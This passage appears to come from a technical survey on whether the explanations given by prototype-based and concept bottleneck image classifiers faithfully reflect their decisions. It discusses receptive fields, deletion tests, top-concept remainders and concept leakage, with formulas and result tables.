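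These results are limited because Alehdaghi and colleagues rank by contribution to a class score, not to the margin, so the ranking may favour evidence that the runner-up shares. They also don't compare either ranking with random removals. A larger drop doesn't always mean a better explanation, since it also depends on how redundant the network is. In their tests, removing the top concept caused a drop of 71.42 when PCMNet divided a bird into four parts, but only 52.5 with nine.

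PCMNet was designed to use larger and more coherent regions than ProtoPNet's fixed patches. It learns to divide objects into parts without labels for them, groups similar examples of each part within a class, and stores the centre of each group as a concept. Its decision layer receives the similarities to these concepts, but it also receives a second set of features $g$ from outside the parts:

$$o=W_1^{\top}z+W_2^{\top}g+b ,$$

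where $z$ holds the concept activations and $o$ the class scores. On Stanford Cars, a version that used only $g$ reached an accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 87.5% for the full network. The second path can therefore carry enough information to classify most cars by itself. An explanation that lists only the concepts in $z$ would leave out this path, even if it ranked them by contribution.

### Sparse, non-negative weights

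PIP-Net is designed to keep the complete calculation short enough to show. At each position in the image, the prototypes' scores sum to 1, and training pushes nearly all of that total toward a single prototype. A prototype's activation is its highest score at any position, so it lies between 0 and 1 and ideally indicates whether the prototype is present. The decision layer has no negative weights, and over 99% of its weights are zero.

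Nauta and colleagues obtain so many zeros by replacing the class scores during training with $\log\big((p\,\omega)^2+1\big)$, where $p$ holds the activations and $\omega$ the weights. Because of the logarithm, the network gains less from increasing a score that is already high, and so gains relatively more from reducing the weights of irrelevant prototypes. After training, the class score is again the sum of each weight times its activation.

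On CUB200, the ConvNeXt version reached an accuracy of 84.3%. On average, ten prototypes per photograph had an activation above 0.1 and a non-zero weight for at least one species, and four of these had a non-zero weight for the output species. A list of these ten would reproduce nearly the whole calculation for every species, leaving out only prototypes with activations below 0.1. A user could use it to work out by hand the output species' margin over any other species. For ProtoPNet, the list would need 2,000 entries.

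This closes the downstream gap, provided the display shows all ten. The four entries for the output species are not enough, because classes can share prototypes, and a shared prototype may add just as much to the runner-up's score. Non-negative weights ensure that no prototype lowers a class's score, but a prototype can still reduce the class's margin over a rival if it has a larger weight for the rival.

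The ten entries still don't guarantee the output in the sense that Soria and colleagues require. PIP-Net's weights allow a more direct method, which starts with all the prototypes that have a non-zero weight for the output class. These fix that class's score. The highest score a rival $k$ could reach is then

$$\sum_{j\ \text{listed}} w_{j,k}\,a_j+\sum_{j\ \text{unlisted}} w_{j,k},$$

because no activation exceeds 1. If this is too high, the method adds the prototype with the largest value of $(1-a_j)\,w_{j,k}$. This is typically something that would count strongly for the rival and is *absent* from the photograph. On Oxford Pet, such lists contained 30 ± 16 prototypes, whereas Nauta and colleagues counted only four relevant prototypes present in a typical photograph. The figures come from separately trained networks, but much of the difference probably consists of absences. A display of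 what the network found cannot include these, although the output may depend on them.

### Prototypes near the class boundary

Wang and colleagues changed the position of the prototypes instead of the weights. They argue that ProtoPNet's training pushes the prototypes of different classes as far apart as possible, which leaves them far from the boundary between classes, where the difficult decisions lie. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, by contrast relies on the training examples closest to the boundary. Their network, ST-ProtoPNet, adds the class scores of two branches. One branch learns "support" prototypes, using an extra training term that rewards similarity between the prototypes of different classes, while the other learns "trivial" prototypes, using a term that rewards dissimilarity.

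The combination improved accuracy. On cropped bird photographs with one underlying network, VGG19, ST-ProtoPNet reached 83.2%, compared with 77.6% for ProtoPNet. The support prototypes also focused on the birds, while some of the trivial prototypes for albatrosses had learned to represent the surface of the sea.

It is tempting to expect prototypes near the boundary to give better answers to "why this species rather than that one?", since they capture what similar birds have in common and where they differ. But moving the prototypes of two classes closer together also makes their activations more alike. If $z$, $p$ and $q$ are vectors of length 1 and the network measures similarity by their product, then

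$$\lvert z\cdot p-z\cdot q\rvert\ \le\ \lVert p-q\rVert .$$

A photograph that closely matches one of the winning species' support prototypes may therefore match one of the runner-up's almost as closely. The match alone is then weaker evidence about the margin than it would be in ProtoPNet, so it is more important to show both species' contributions.

When a model has two branches, an explanation can also leave out one of them. In the auklet example, the support branch contributed 22.925 to the class score and the trivial branch 20.313, so showing only the support prototypes would omit nearly half of the evidence for the class.

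Wang and colleagues report a better deletion score than ProtoPNet's, 5.74% against 7.39%, where lower is better. They averaged the heat maps of all the prototypes of a class and removed pixels in the order given by the average map. The result supports the maps of the class as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the few prototypes a user would see decided the output.

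## Prototype networks: what produced the match

Even if a match to a woodpecker's head did decide the output, the explanation can still mislead readers about what produced that match. A box around the head in the new photograph, next to a head from a training photograph, suggests that the pixels in the box raised the activation and that they did so because the two heads look alike, but either inference can be wrong.

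### Why the box can be in the wrong place

ProtoPNet compares each prototype with the cells of a seven-by-seven grid, so we know exactly which cell matched best. It is harder to know which pixels gave that cell its values. Each layer of an image network computes a value from a small square of values in the layer before, often three by three, and those values in turn depend on squares in earlier layers. The *receptive field* of a cell is the set of pixels that can affect it. If layer $\ell$ uses squares $k_\ell$ values wide and moves them $s_\ell$ positions at a time, the width of the receptive field is

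$$r_\ell=r_{\ell-1}+(k_\ell-1)\,s_1 s_2\cdots s_{\ell-1},\qquad r_0=1 .$$

Two layers with three-by-three squares give a receptive field 5 pixels wide, or 7 if the first layer moves two positions at a time. Over dozens of layers, the receptive field can become wider than the photograph. *This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) gives a width of 427 pixels for ResNet-50, while ProtoPNet's photographs are 224 pixels wide. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average receptive field covers the whole image in most of the networks that earlier prototype papers tested. The smallest, in VGG19, covers about 70% of the image.

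The display ignores all this when it enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph. Each cell then covers a square 32 pixels wide, as if it depended only on those pixels. The box is the smallest that contains the highest 5% of the enlarged values. ProtoPNet's published code calculates the receptive fields but never uses them, as Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues point out in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023).

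Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, give a counterexample small enough to follow by hand. A picture of three by three pixels is blank except for the top left corner. Each of two layers copies the value diagonally above and to the left of its current position, and the second layer moves two positions at a time:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

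Enlarging the last grid highlights the bottom right of the picture, although only the top left pixel had any effect. Wolf and colleagues chose these weights by hand, so the example shows that enlargement can fail but not that it often does in trained networks.

### Changing only what lies outside the box

If the box contains everything that produced the match, changes elsewhere in the photograph should not affect the match. Sacha, Jura and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs of CUB200 in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023). For each test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest activation and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged activation map. They then searched, in 40 small steps, for changes to the pixels outside the box that would lower the activation. They also measured how far the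 box moved, as the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them.

The last two columns of the table refer to networks they retrained to reduce the problem, using the best of the settings they tried.

| Network | Fall in activation | Shift of the box | Accuracy before and after the changes | Fall in activation, retrained | Accuracy before the changes, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
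| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4%, 68.2% | 1.7% | 76.5% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5%, 70.4% | 1.7% | 82.9% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8%, 76.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6%, 75.8% | 0.1% | 82.6% |

The activation of ProtoPNet's best match fell by almost a quarter on average, though nothing inside the box had changed. An average of 13.5 more prototypes from wrong classes then ranked above it. TesNet's matches were much more stable, even when Sacha and colleagues left out its special training terms. They suspect this is because TesNet measures similarity by projecting cells onto prototypes instead of measuring distances.

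The search looks for the most damaging changes, so these numbers measure how much a match *can* depend on its surroundings, not how much of the activation in the original photograph came from outside the box. The changes may have added something that suppresses the match, in which case the original match depended on its surroundings only in that nothing there interfered with it.

The retraining has two parts. One hides everything outside a prototype's region and penalises the network if the similarity map changes. The other covers random rectangles in the training photographs with grey or noise. Neither reduced accuracy in the versions shown, but the penalty made training take about 40% longer. At the highest penalty strength, ProtoTree's accuracy fell to 72.4%. ProtoPool improved only slightly at any strength.

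### Tracing the match back to pixels

Another repair leaves the network alone and replaces the enlarged map. *This looks more like that* introduced *prototypical relevance propagation*, or PRP, which starts from the activation and distributes it backwards through the layers. If unit $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to the total input $z_j$ of unit $j$ in the next layer, it receives a proportional share of that unit's relevance $R_j$:

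$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

In the horse photograph mentioned earlier, the corner marked by the enlarged map contains both grass and a photographer's watermark. The PRP map places the relevance on the watermark's text. Most of the network's prototypes for such a class had picked up the artefact to some degree, so deleting the affected prototypes was not a practical fix.

Xu-Darme and colleagues compared PRP with enlargement and with SmoothGrad, which averages the network's sensitivity to each pixel over noisy copies of the image. They deleted up to 2% of each image and measured the similarity that remained in the cell that had originally matched best. The table gives the areas under the resulting deletion curves, scaled so that 200 means the deletions had no effect. All four networks use ResNet-50.

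| Network and images | Enlargement | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 142 | 132 | 121 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 176 | 141 | 136 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 190 | 164 | 130 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 181 | 168 | 142 |

For ProtoTree on bird images, a value of 190 means that deleting the pixels the standard display marks as most important left, on average, 95% of the similarity.

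A misplaced box can also make a network look biased. The enlarged maps placed 51.9% of ProtoTree's matches in test photographs of birds almost entirely on the background, while PRP placed only 0.5% there. The correction was much smaller for ProtoPNet, whose photographs were already cropped to the bird. Its share fell from 8.8% to 8.0% with ResNet-50 and from 23.3% to 16.6% with VGG19, so the VGG19 version does seem to match a fair amount of background. Better maps can therefore show that an apparent bias was a mapping error, as with ProtoTree, or reveal a real fault, as with the horse.

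The deletion results also qualify the argument from receptive fields. In ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, deleting less than 2% of the pixels removed over 80% of a typical prototype's similarity to its own training image. With VGG19, which has a smaller receptive field, the same drop required deleting about 7%. A cell that could depend on every pixel may in practice depend mostly on a few, and the theoretical size of its receptive field is a poor guide to how many. Like any removal test, deletion doesn't show that those pixels alone would produce the match.

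Wolf and colleagues get different results by calculating a Shapley value, the kind of credit that SHAP assigns, for each pixel. These values add up to the total change, relative to a blank input, in the distance between the prototype and its best cell. Their maps for bird prototypes usually cover the head and body, along with large parts of the background. In their removal test, these maps scored over a thousand times better than the enlarged ones in every experiment. The gap is far larger than in the table above, perhaps partly because they measured raw distances, while ProtoPNet's logarithm magnifies small changes near a perfect match.

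PRP and SmoothGrad don't alter the network, so they don't reduce its accuracy. The Shapley method requires small changes to the network, including dropping the logarithm. The main drawback is readability. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are harder to interpret than a box, and when a map spreads over most of a bird, we can no longer simply say "this head looks like that head".

### Smaller receptive fields

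Designing the network so that each cell depends only on a small patch of the image can also make the box accurate. Carmichael and colleagues do this in PixPNet by restricting the network's layers to keep each cell's receptive field small. They calculate the exact receptive field and show that region instead of an enlarged one. They report accuracy competitive with that of other prototype networks.

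Djoumessi and colleagues describe the drawbacks in detail for a medical task. Their Proto-BagNet detects drusen, small deposits under the retina, in scans of 496 by 496 pixels. Each cell depends on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, less than half a percent of the scan. On 498 test scans, the model was 96.8% accurate, compared with 99.8% for a ProtoPNet and 99.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. It made about 16 mistakes, while the ProtoPNet made one. Nearly all of the 16 were missed drusen, which are worse than false alarms in screening.

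Small patches are probably not the main reason, because a network with the same type of backbone but no prototypes reached 98.8%. Djoumessi and colleagues also required the prototypes to differ from each other, limited each one to its own class, and averaged each prototype's five best matches instead of using only the best. They say some of these choices improve interpretability but reduce accuracy.

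The displayed patches account for nearly everything the network used. Djoumessi and colleagues hid all of each scan except the five patches that best matched each of the ten prototypes. These patches can cover at most 22% of a scan. The network separated healthy from diseased scans as well as it did with full scans, with an area under the curve (a standard measure of this ability) of about 0.992 in both cases. When they also hid the patches that matched a disease prototype, the predicted probability of drusen in diseased scans fell by 0.42 on average. An ophthalmologist marked the drusen in 40 scans, and 84% of the patches that the disease prototypes highlighted contained them.

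When Djoumessi and colleagues used the older method of drawing a box around the top 5% of similarities, the box covered nearly the whole retina even for Proto-BagNet, because good matches occurred in several places. Proto-BagNet suits drusen unusually well, since they are small enough to fit inside one patch. A task that depends on how distant parts relate, such as the length of a bird's tail relative to its body, would need larger patches.

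### What the network counts as similar

Even when we know exactly which patch produced a match, we don't know what about it mattered. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that a network's measure of similarity can differ greatly from ours. They changed pixels by at most 8/255 of their range, too little for people to notice, to try to move a match to another part of the bird. In one example, a prototype of a head matched the bird's head before the change and its belly afterward, with an even higher similarity. The network still identified the species correctly.

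In a larger test, they tried this on the five closest prototypes for each of 200 photographs and counted a photograph as a success if at least one match moved. They succeeded for 99.5% of photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training the networks to resist such changes reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34. A smaller receptive field would probably not prevent the problem, because they changed the matching patches themselves.

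Such a mismatch can matter even when nobody tampers with a photograph. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained new networks on images of 200 species, after heavily compressing those of 100 species with JPEG, a common file format. Such a mixture could arise by accident if photographs came from different sources. When the networks were tested on uncompressed photographs, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 44.8% with ResNet-18, and by similar amounts with two other backbones. Photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so accuracy on the compressed half must have dropped by about 71 percentage points. The networks had learned to recognise compression, but the display showed matching parts of birds. Compressing random training images from all species largely solved this and reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most two points.

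*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* presents a method for finding which visual properties a match depends on. The method alters an image's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture and measures how far the similarity falls at the location of the original match. It calibrates the alterations to change the network's internal values by the same average amount, so the five results are comparable. For a prototype as a whole, it averages these falls over the training images, giving more weight to images that match the prototype well.

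Hue, shape and texture strongly affected some prototypes' matches and had little effect on others', while saturation and contrast had moderate effects throughout. One prototype showing red webbed feet depended mostly on hue and very little on shape, although people might take it to represent webbed feet. Its closest matches from other species had red feet. Another prototype shows a red eye but also matched black-eyed birds because it responded to the dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican look nearly the same to a person, but one depended mainly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

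A phrase such as "similar mainly in hue" would correct many misreadings without reducing accuracy, though producing it takes five extra runs per image. The method covers only the properties someone thought to test, so it would not have identified compression unless that was on the list. The properties also overlap, since smoothing away texture can blur shapes. Because the alterations apply to the whole image, they don't show which pixels mattered. Finding those pixels still requires PRP or a small receptive field.

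The stored picture can be a poor guide to what a prototype represents. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes in a bird classifier with pieces of car photographs that had similar internal values, then adjusted the network. Their best version classified 85.7% of birds correctly, against 87.2% with bird prototypes, although the smallest network lost almost seven percentage points. This shows that good accuracy is not evidence that the pictures are meaningful. It doesn't show that ordinary prototypes are equally arbitrary, because Baniecki and Biecek searched for misleading pictures. Any user would notice that car pictures were wrong, but few would notice pictures of bird species from outside the collection, which worked about as well.

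Baniecki and Biecek also altered PIP-Nets for medical images so that a small mark in the corner of an image changed the output but left the explanation much the same. PIP-Net computes its output only from prototype activations, so some of them must have changed, but a user comparing the highlighted patches could easily miss the mark that caused the change.

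## Concept bottleneck models: the top concepts and the remainder

A prototype network shows users a stored picture, but they have to work out which of its features mattered. A *concept bottleneck model* uses named features instead. It first scores an input for concepts such as "yellow head" or "long beak", then computes its output from those scores. An explanation usually lists the few concepts that contributed most. This list can mislead users if unlisted concepts decided the output, or if a listed concept decided it because its score carries information unrelated to its name.

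### From concept scores to class scores

The model starts with an ordinary image network, which turns a photograph into a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers. In the simplest version, the remaining two layers only multiply and add:

$$a=W_C\,z,\qquad s=W_F\,a+b .$$

Each row of $W_C$ produces the activation of one concept, so $a$ holds the concept scores. $W_F$ holds the decision layer's weights, $b$ holds a fixed number for each class, and $s$ holds the class scores.

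The first models of this kind needed people to label the concepts in every training image. Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the labellers with other AI models. Their method, LF-CBM, prompts the language model GPT-3 to list the important features of each class and filters the answers. It then uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, to score the training images for each concept, and trains $W_C$ to follow those scores. Their bird model uses 211 concepts and is 74.31% accurate on CUB, against 76.70% for an ordinary network. Its decision layer has between 25 and 35 non-zero weights per species, so the full calculation for one species has about 30 terms.

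LF-CBM rescales each concept score so that the average training image gets 0. A negative score means "less than average", and explanations display it as "NOT" followed by the concept. If the weight is also negative, the contribution is positive, so an absence can count as evidence. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) uses the same reference point. The contribution of concept $j$ to class $c$ is $w_{j,c}(p_j-\bar p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the concept's predicted probability and $\bar p_j$ is its average over the training images. For a rose-breasted grosbeak, the two largest contributions came from a belly and a breast that were not solid in pattern. The list also included "NOT black bill color", although the predicted probability of a black bill was 0.20, which is below average but not zero.

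### When the remainder decides

Suppose each class has 30 concepts with non-zero weights, and classes $c$ and $k$ share none of these concepts. The contributions for one photograph are as follows.

| | Class $c$ | Class $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest contributions | 5 × 1.00 = 5.00 | 5 × 1.20 = 6.00 |
| Other 25 contributions | 25 × 0.10 = 2.50 | 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 |
| Class score | 7.50 | 6.25 |

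The output is $c$, with a margin of 1.25. Each concept in a top-five list for $c$ contributes ten times as much as any concept left out. But $k$ has the stronger top five, and $c$ wins only because of its 25 small contributions. If all 25 were zeroed, $k$ would win by 6.25 to 5.00. Zeroing any one of the listed concepts would still leave $c$ ahead by 0.25.

Remainders of this size occur in trained models. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) prints top-five lists for several bird models and adds a line for the sum of all other concepts. In one LF-CBM list, the five entries add up to 7.10 and the rest to 4.22. In another, the rest contribute about as much as the top five together. LaBo, which also scores its concepts with CLIP, has a dense decision layer and a very large number of concepts. In one of its lists, each of the five entries contributes 0.02 and the rest contribute 41.25,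 so the list accounts for about 0.2% of the class score. In an LM4CV list, the four largest contributions add up to about 376, and the unlisted concepts together subtract 171.5.

### Keeping five weights per class

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether five concepts per class are enough to reproduce these models' outputs on CUB. For each species, they kept the five weights with the largest magnitude and set the rest to zero. They then counted how many predictions changed.

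| Model | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 0.12% |
| LF-CBM | 49.21% |
| LaBo | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | 98.34% |

VLG-CBM is their own model, and they trained its decision layer to have five non-zero weights per class on average. The pruning therefore removed almost nothing, and the 0.12% was largely to be expected. The other three numbers are more informative. For about half of the photographs, LF-CBM's output depended on weights outside the top five.

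Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a list of the five top contributions doesn't faithfully explain all of these models' decisions. That is probably right, but they didn't test the lists that users see. They selected concepts by weight, whereas a list for one photograph ranks them by contribution. A concept with the sixth-largest weight can top the list if its score is high enough.

The test also prunes every class. In the numerical example, keeping each class's own top five concepts would leave 5.00 for $c$ and 6.00 for $k$, so the output would change. If we instead kept only the five concepts listed for $c$ and zeroed the rest, $k$ would lose all its evidence and $c$ would win by 5.00 to 0. A list can therefore pass the keep-only test while omitting the evidence that decided between the two classes.

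*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test of the second kind, with a very different result. For each photograph, the test ranks concepts by their contribution, keeps the top five and removes the rest. Accuracy on CUB stayed at 76.46%, the same as with all concepts, partly because each prediction in that model depends on only about ten concepts. The test also favours the original output, because it keeps the concepts that most support it. The paper finds that the top concepts carry much more of the relevant information than randomly chosen concepts that also contributed positively. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show that five concepts explain why the top class scored higher than the second.

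### The Number of Effective Concepts

Srivastava and colleagues recommend training the model so that it has no large remainder. They measure this with the *Number of Effective Concepts*, or NEC, which is the average number of non-zero weights per class. With $C$ classes and $k$ concepts,

$$\text{NEC}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\{w_{j,c}\neq 0\}.$$

Training reaches a target of 5 by penalizing the decision layer's weights, relaxing the penalty step by step until the count is close to the target, and then removing the smallest excess weights. PIP-Net's sparse decision layer serves the same purpose for prototypes.

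VLG-CBM also changes how the model learns its concepts. An object detector looks for each concept in the training images, and VLG-CBM drops those it never finds, such as "loud music". The resulting lists can be very short. In a list of five concepts for one image of a bobolink, "black v on the back" contributed 4.30 and the other four together 2.29, while everything outside the list contributed 0.03.

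The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5 and, after the slash, average accuracy over six NEC settings from 5 to 30. The last column is for models whose concept layer consists of random numbers.

| Images and underlying network | VLG-CBM | LF-CBM | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 75.79% / 75.82% | 53.51% / 69.11% | 68.91% / 73.44% |
| CUB, CLIP | 60.38% / 66.03% | 31.35% / 52.70% | 25.37% / 40.13% |
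| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 73.15% / 73.98% | 60.30% / 67.92% | 41.49% / 61.97% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 59.74% / 62.70% | 52.88% / 62.24% | 18.04% / 39.63% |

How much accuracy a short list loses depends heavily on the model. On CUB, with a ResNet-18 already trained to recognise the same 200 species, VLG-CBM does as well with five weights per class as its average over longer lists, and its accuracy is less than a point below the ordinary network's 76.70%. With CLIP, a general-purpose network, VLG-CBM's accuracy at an NEC of 5 is almost six points below its average. LF-CBM loses much more in both cases. Gains seem to be small above about 30 concepts. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports only slight improvements across settings of 30, 50, 100 and all concepts on five datasets, with the largest on Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

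*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) objects to NEC as a measure of explanations because it limits how many concepts a model can use when there are few classes. With ten classes and an NEC of 5, the model can use at most 50 concepts, however varied the images are. The paper proposes counting contributions instead of weights. Its *Number of Contributing Concepts* is the average number of concepts needed to cover a given share, such as 95%, of the total absolute contribution to a class. In the numerical example, class $c$ would need 27 of its 30 concepts to reach 95%.

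That better describes how concentrated a class score is, but the concepts that make up 95% of a score may still not explain the output. If the remaining 5% is larger than the margin over the rival class, it can change which class wins. A low NEC avoids this problem because no part of the score is left out, provided the display also includes the rival's concepts.

### Random concepts

A complete list of contributions can still be a poor explanation. Srivastava and colleagues show a LaBo explanation for a photograph of a yellow bird at an NEC of 5. It includes contributions of 0.37 from "yellow head is thought to be a sign of maturity and wisdom" and 0.15 from "series of high, thin 'peeps'". The arithmetic is correct, but a photograph has no sound, so the "peeps" concept's score must have measured something else.

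The random models in the table are an extreme case. Srivastava and colleagues filled $W_C$ with random numbers, left it untrained and fitted only the decision layer. They also proved a theorem about why this can work. Let $f(z)=w^{\top}z+b$ be any linear classifier's score, computed directly from the $d$ features of the underlying network. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which is the variance of $z$ along its most variable direction. If we draw $k$ random concept directions from a standard normal distribution and fit the best linear function of the $k$ concept scores to $f$, the expected squared error satisfies

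$$E(k)\le\begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2, & k<d,\\[2mm] 0, & k\ge d.\end{cases}$$

The proof uses the fact that the fitted function can reproduce only the part of $w$ in the span of the random directions. On average, a random $k$-dimensional space captures a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$ and misses $1-k/d$. The variance of the missing part's contribution to the score is at most $\lambda_{\max}$ times the missing part's squared length. With $d$ or more random directions, the span is the whole space with probability 1, so nothing is missing.

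A case with $d=2$ shows what this means for names. Suppose the classifier's score is $3z_1+z_2$, and two arbitrary concept directions are $a_1=z_1+z_2$ and $a_2=z_1-z_2$. Then

$$2a_1+a_2=3z_1+z_2 ,$$

so a decision layer with weights 2 and 1 reproduces the classifier exactly. We could call $a_1$ "long beak" and $a_2$ "yellow belly", or swap the names, without changing any output. For an input with $z_1=2$ and $z_2=1$, "long beak" contributes 6 of the total of 7. Zeroing it could well flip the output, so it would pass the but-for test, yet beak length had nothing to do with it. The feature is a difference-maker, but its name doesn't explain the output.

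The theorem is about random directions, but its second part extends to trained ones. For ImageNet, LF-CBM has 4,505 concepts on top of a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features. If those concept directions span the feature space, a dense decision layer could reproduce any linear classifier on the original features, whatever the concepts mean. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model uses its concepts as named.

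A sparse decision layer makes this harder because it can't combine all the directions freely. Srivastava and colleagues recommend a low NEC partly for this reason, and their results with CLIP support it, since random concepts reach only 25.37% accuracy on CUB at an NEC of 5. But with the ResNet-18 trained on birds, random concepts reach 68.91%, over 15 points more than LF-CBM's named concepts. Five weights per class were enough to reach that accuracy with meaningless directions, probably because the underlying network had already separated the species. So a low NEC limits the remainder but doesn't ensure that the concept names are right.

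### Leakage

*Leakage* is information about the answer that concept scores carry beyond what the concept names convey. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, demonstrate it with small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Their model has eight concepts. Two are broad ("clothes" and "goods"), and the other six sort the classes into groups such as "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so the true concepts don't distinguish them. Someone who knew only the true concepts could get at most one class per group right, or six of the ten classes. That limits accuracy to 60%, but an ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91.19%.

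The concept scores must have carried the extra information. For example, the model could give T-shirts a score of 0.95 for "tops" and pullovers 0.85, and the decision layer could learn to use the difference. Both scores would correctly indicate a top, so the difference would not lower concept accuracy, which was 96.74%. When Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which removes such differences, classification accuracy fell to the 60% limit. The explanation "T-shirt, because it is a top" would have named the right feature but left out what distinguished the T-shirt from a pullover.

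One measure of leakage is how far a model's accuracy exceeds the highest accuracy the true concepts allow. This is easy to interpret, but it can detect leakage only if the concept set is incomplete. In the version of CUB tested, the true concepts identify every species, so the limit is 100% and no model can exceed it, however much information its concept scores leak.

A second measure uses mutual information, $I$, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, compare how much the predicted score $\hat c_i$ of concept $i$ and its true value $c_i$ reveal about the right answer $y$. The difference is

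$$G_i=I(y;\hat c_i)-I(y;c_i).$$

The concept's leakage is $G_i/H(y)$, or zero if $G_i$ is negative, where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing anything. In a model that sorts news articles by topic, concepts the model detected poorly leaked more about the topic than those it detected well. Moreau and colleagues regard leakage as a threat to faithfulness and penalize it during training. They report that this sharply reduces leakage while matching the accuracy of models without concepts. But their "true" concept values are similarity scores from other AI models, so the measure can't detect errors that those models share with the one being tested.

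A low leakage score doesn't show that the concepts decided the output either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies this measure to four designs. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scores 0.0523 and an energy-based version only 0.0017. But the energy-based model predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so there is little reason for its concept scores to carry extra information.

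### Is leakage always harmful?

In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argued that it isn't. Real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing beyond its named concepts will often be too inaccurate to be useful. On this view, leakage is *benign* if it meets two conditions. Let $X$ be the image, $Y$ the answer, $C$ the true concepts, $\hat C$ the predicted ones and $R$ everything else that the decision layer receives. For a model that keeps $R$ separate from the concept scores, the conditions are

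$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;\hat C_i\mid R,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}),$$

where $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. The first condition, *sufficiency*, requires $R$ to hold whatever the image reveals about the answer that the true concepts don't. The second, *localisation*, requires each concept's own information to stay in that concept's score, so that a user who corrects the score changes the right thing.

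Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB with only 22 of its 112 concepts. One model had 500 unnamed features next to the 22 named ones. Its training included an extra penalty for errors made when all the predicted concepts are replaced with true ones. The comparison model had no unnamed features, and its decision layer learned from true concepts only, which gives it no opportunity to exploit leakage. The results favoured the leaky model:

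- Its accuracy was 73.31%, against 47.61% for the comparison model.
- It detected the named concepts about equally well.
- Replacing predicted concepts with true ones improved its accuracy. Without the extra penalty, such corrections did nothing for some leaky models or made them worse.
- For the average species, 4.31 of the five features with the largest weights were the same in both models. Two copies of the comparison model, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45.

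Espinosa Zarlenga sees the last result as strong evidence that the two models use concepts in similar ways, and asks why we should call only one of them interpretable. But the accuracies imply that the models gave different outputs for at least a quarter of the photographs. If their top five features are nearly identical, those features can't account for the difference. Most of it presumably came from many small contributions by the 500 unnamed features, as in the numerical example above. So the overlap is better evidence against top-five lists than in favour of leakage.

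Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse why a bird belongs to a species with why a model output that species. Incomplete concepts can't explain the first, but if the model uses nothing else, they fully explain its output, even when it is wrong.

The results on correction are more persuasive. Users may want to tell a model that a bird has black wings and get a better answer, and the experiment shows that leakage doesn't have to prevent this. In October 2026, however, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions don't guarantee that a correction will help. Localisation can hold exactly, and sufficiency can hold as closely as we like, while correcting a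 concept increases the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount.

For example, suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions using one named concept, which it sometimes gets wrong, and one unnamed feature, which records whether the correct answer matches the predicted concept. The model outputs the predicted concept's value when the feature records a match and the opposite value otherwise, so it is always right. If a user corrects a wrong concept score but leaves the unnamed feature unchanged, the model will give the wrong answer.

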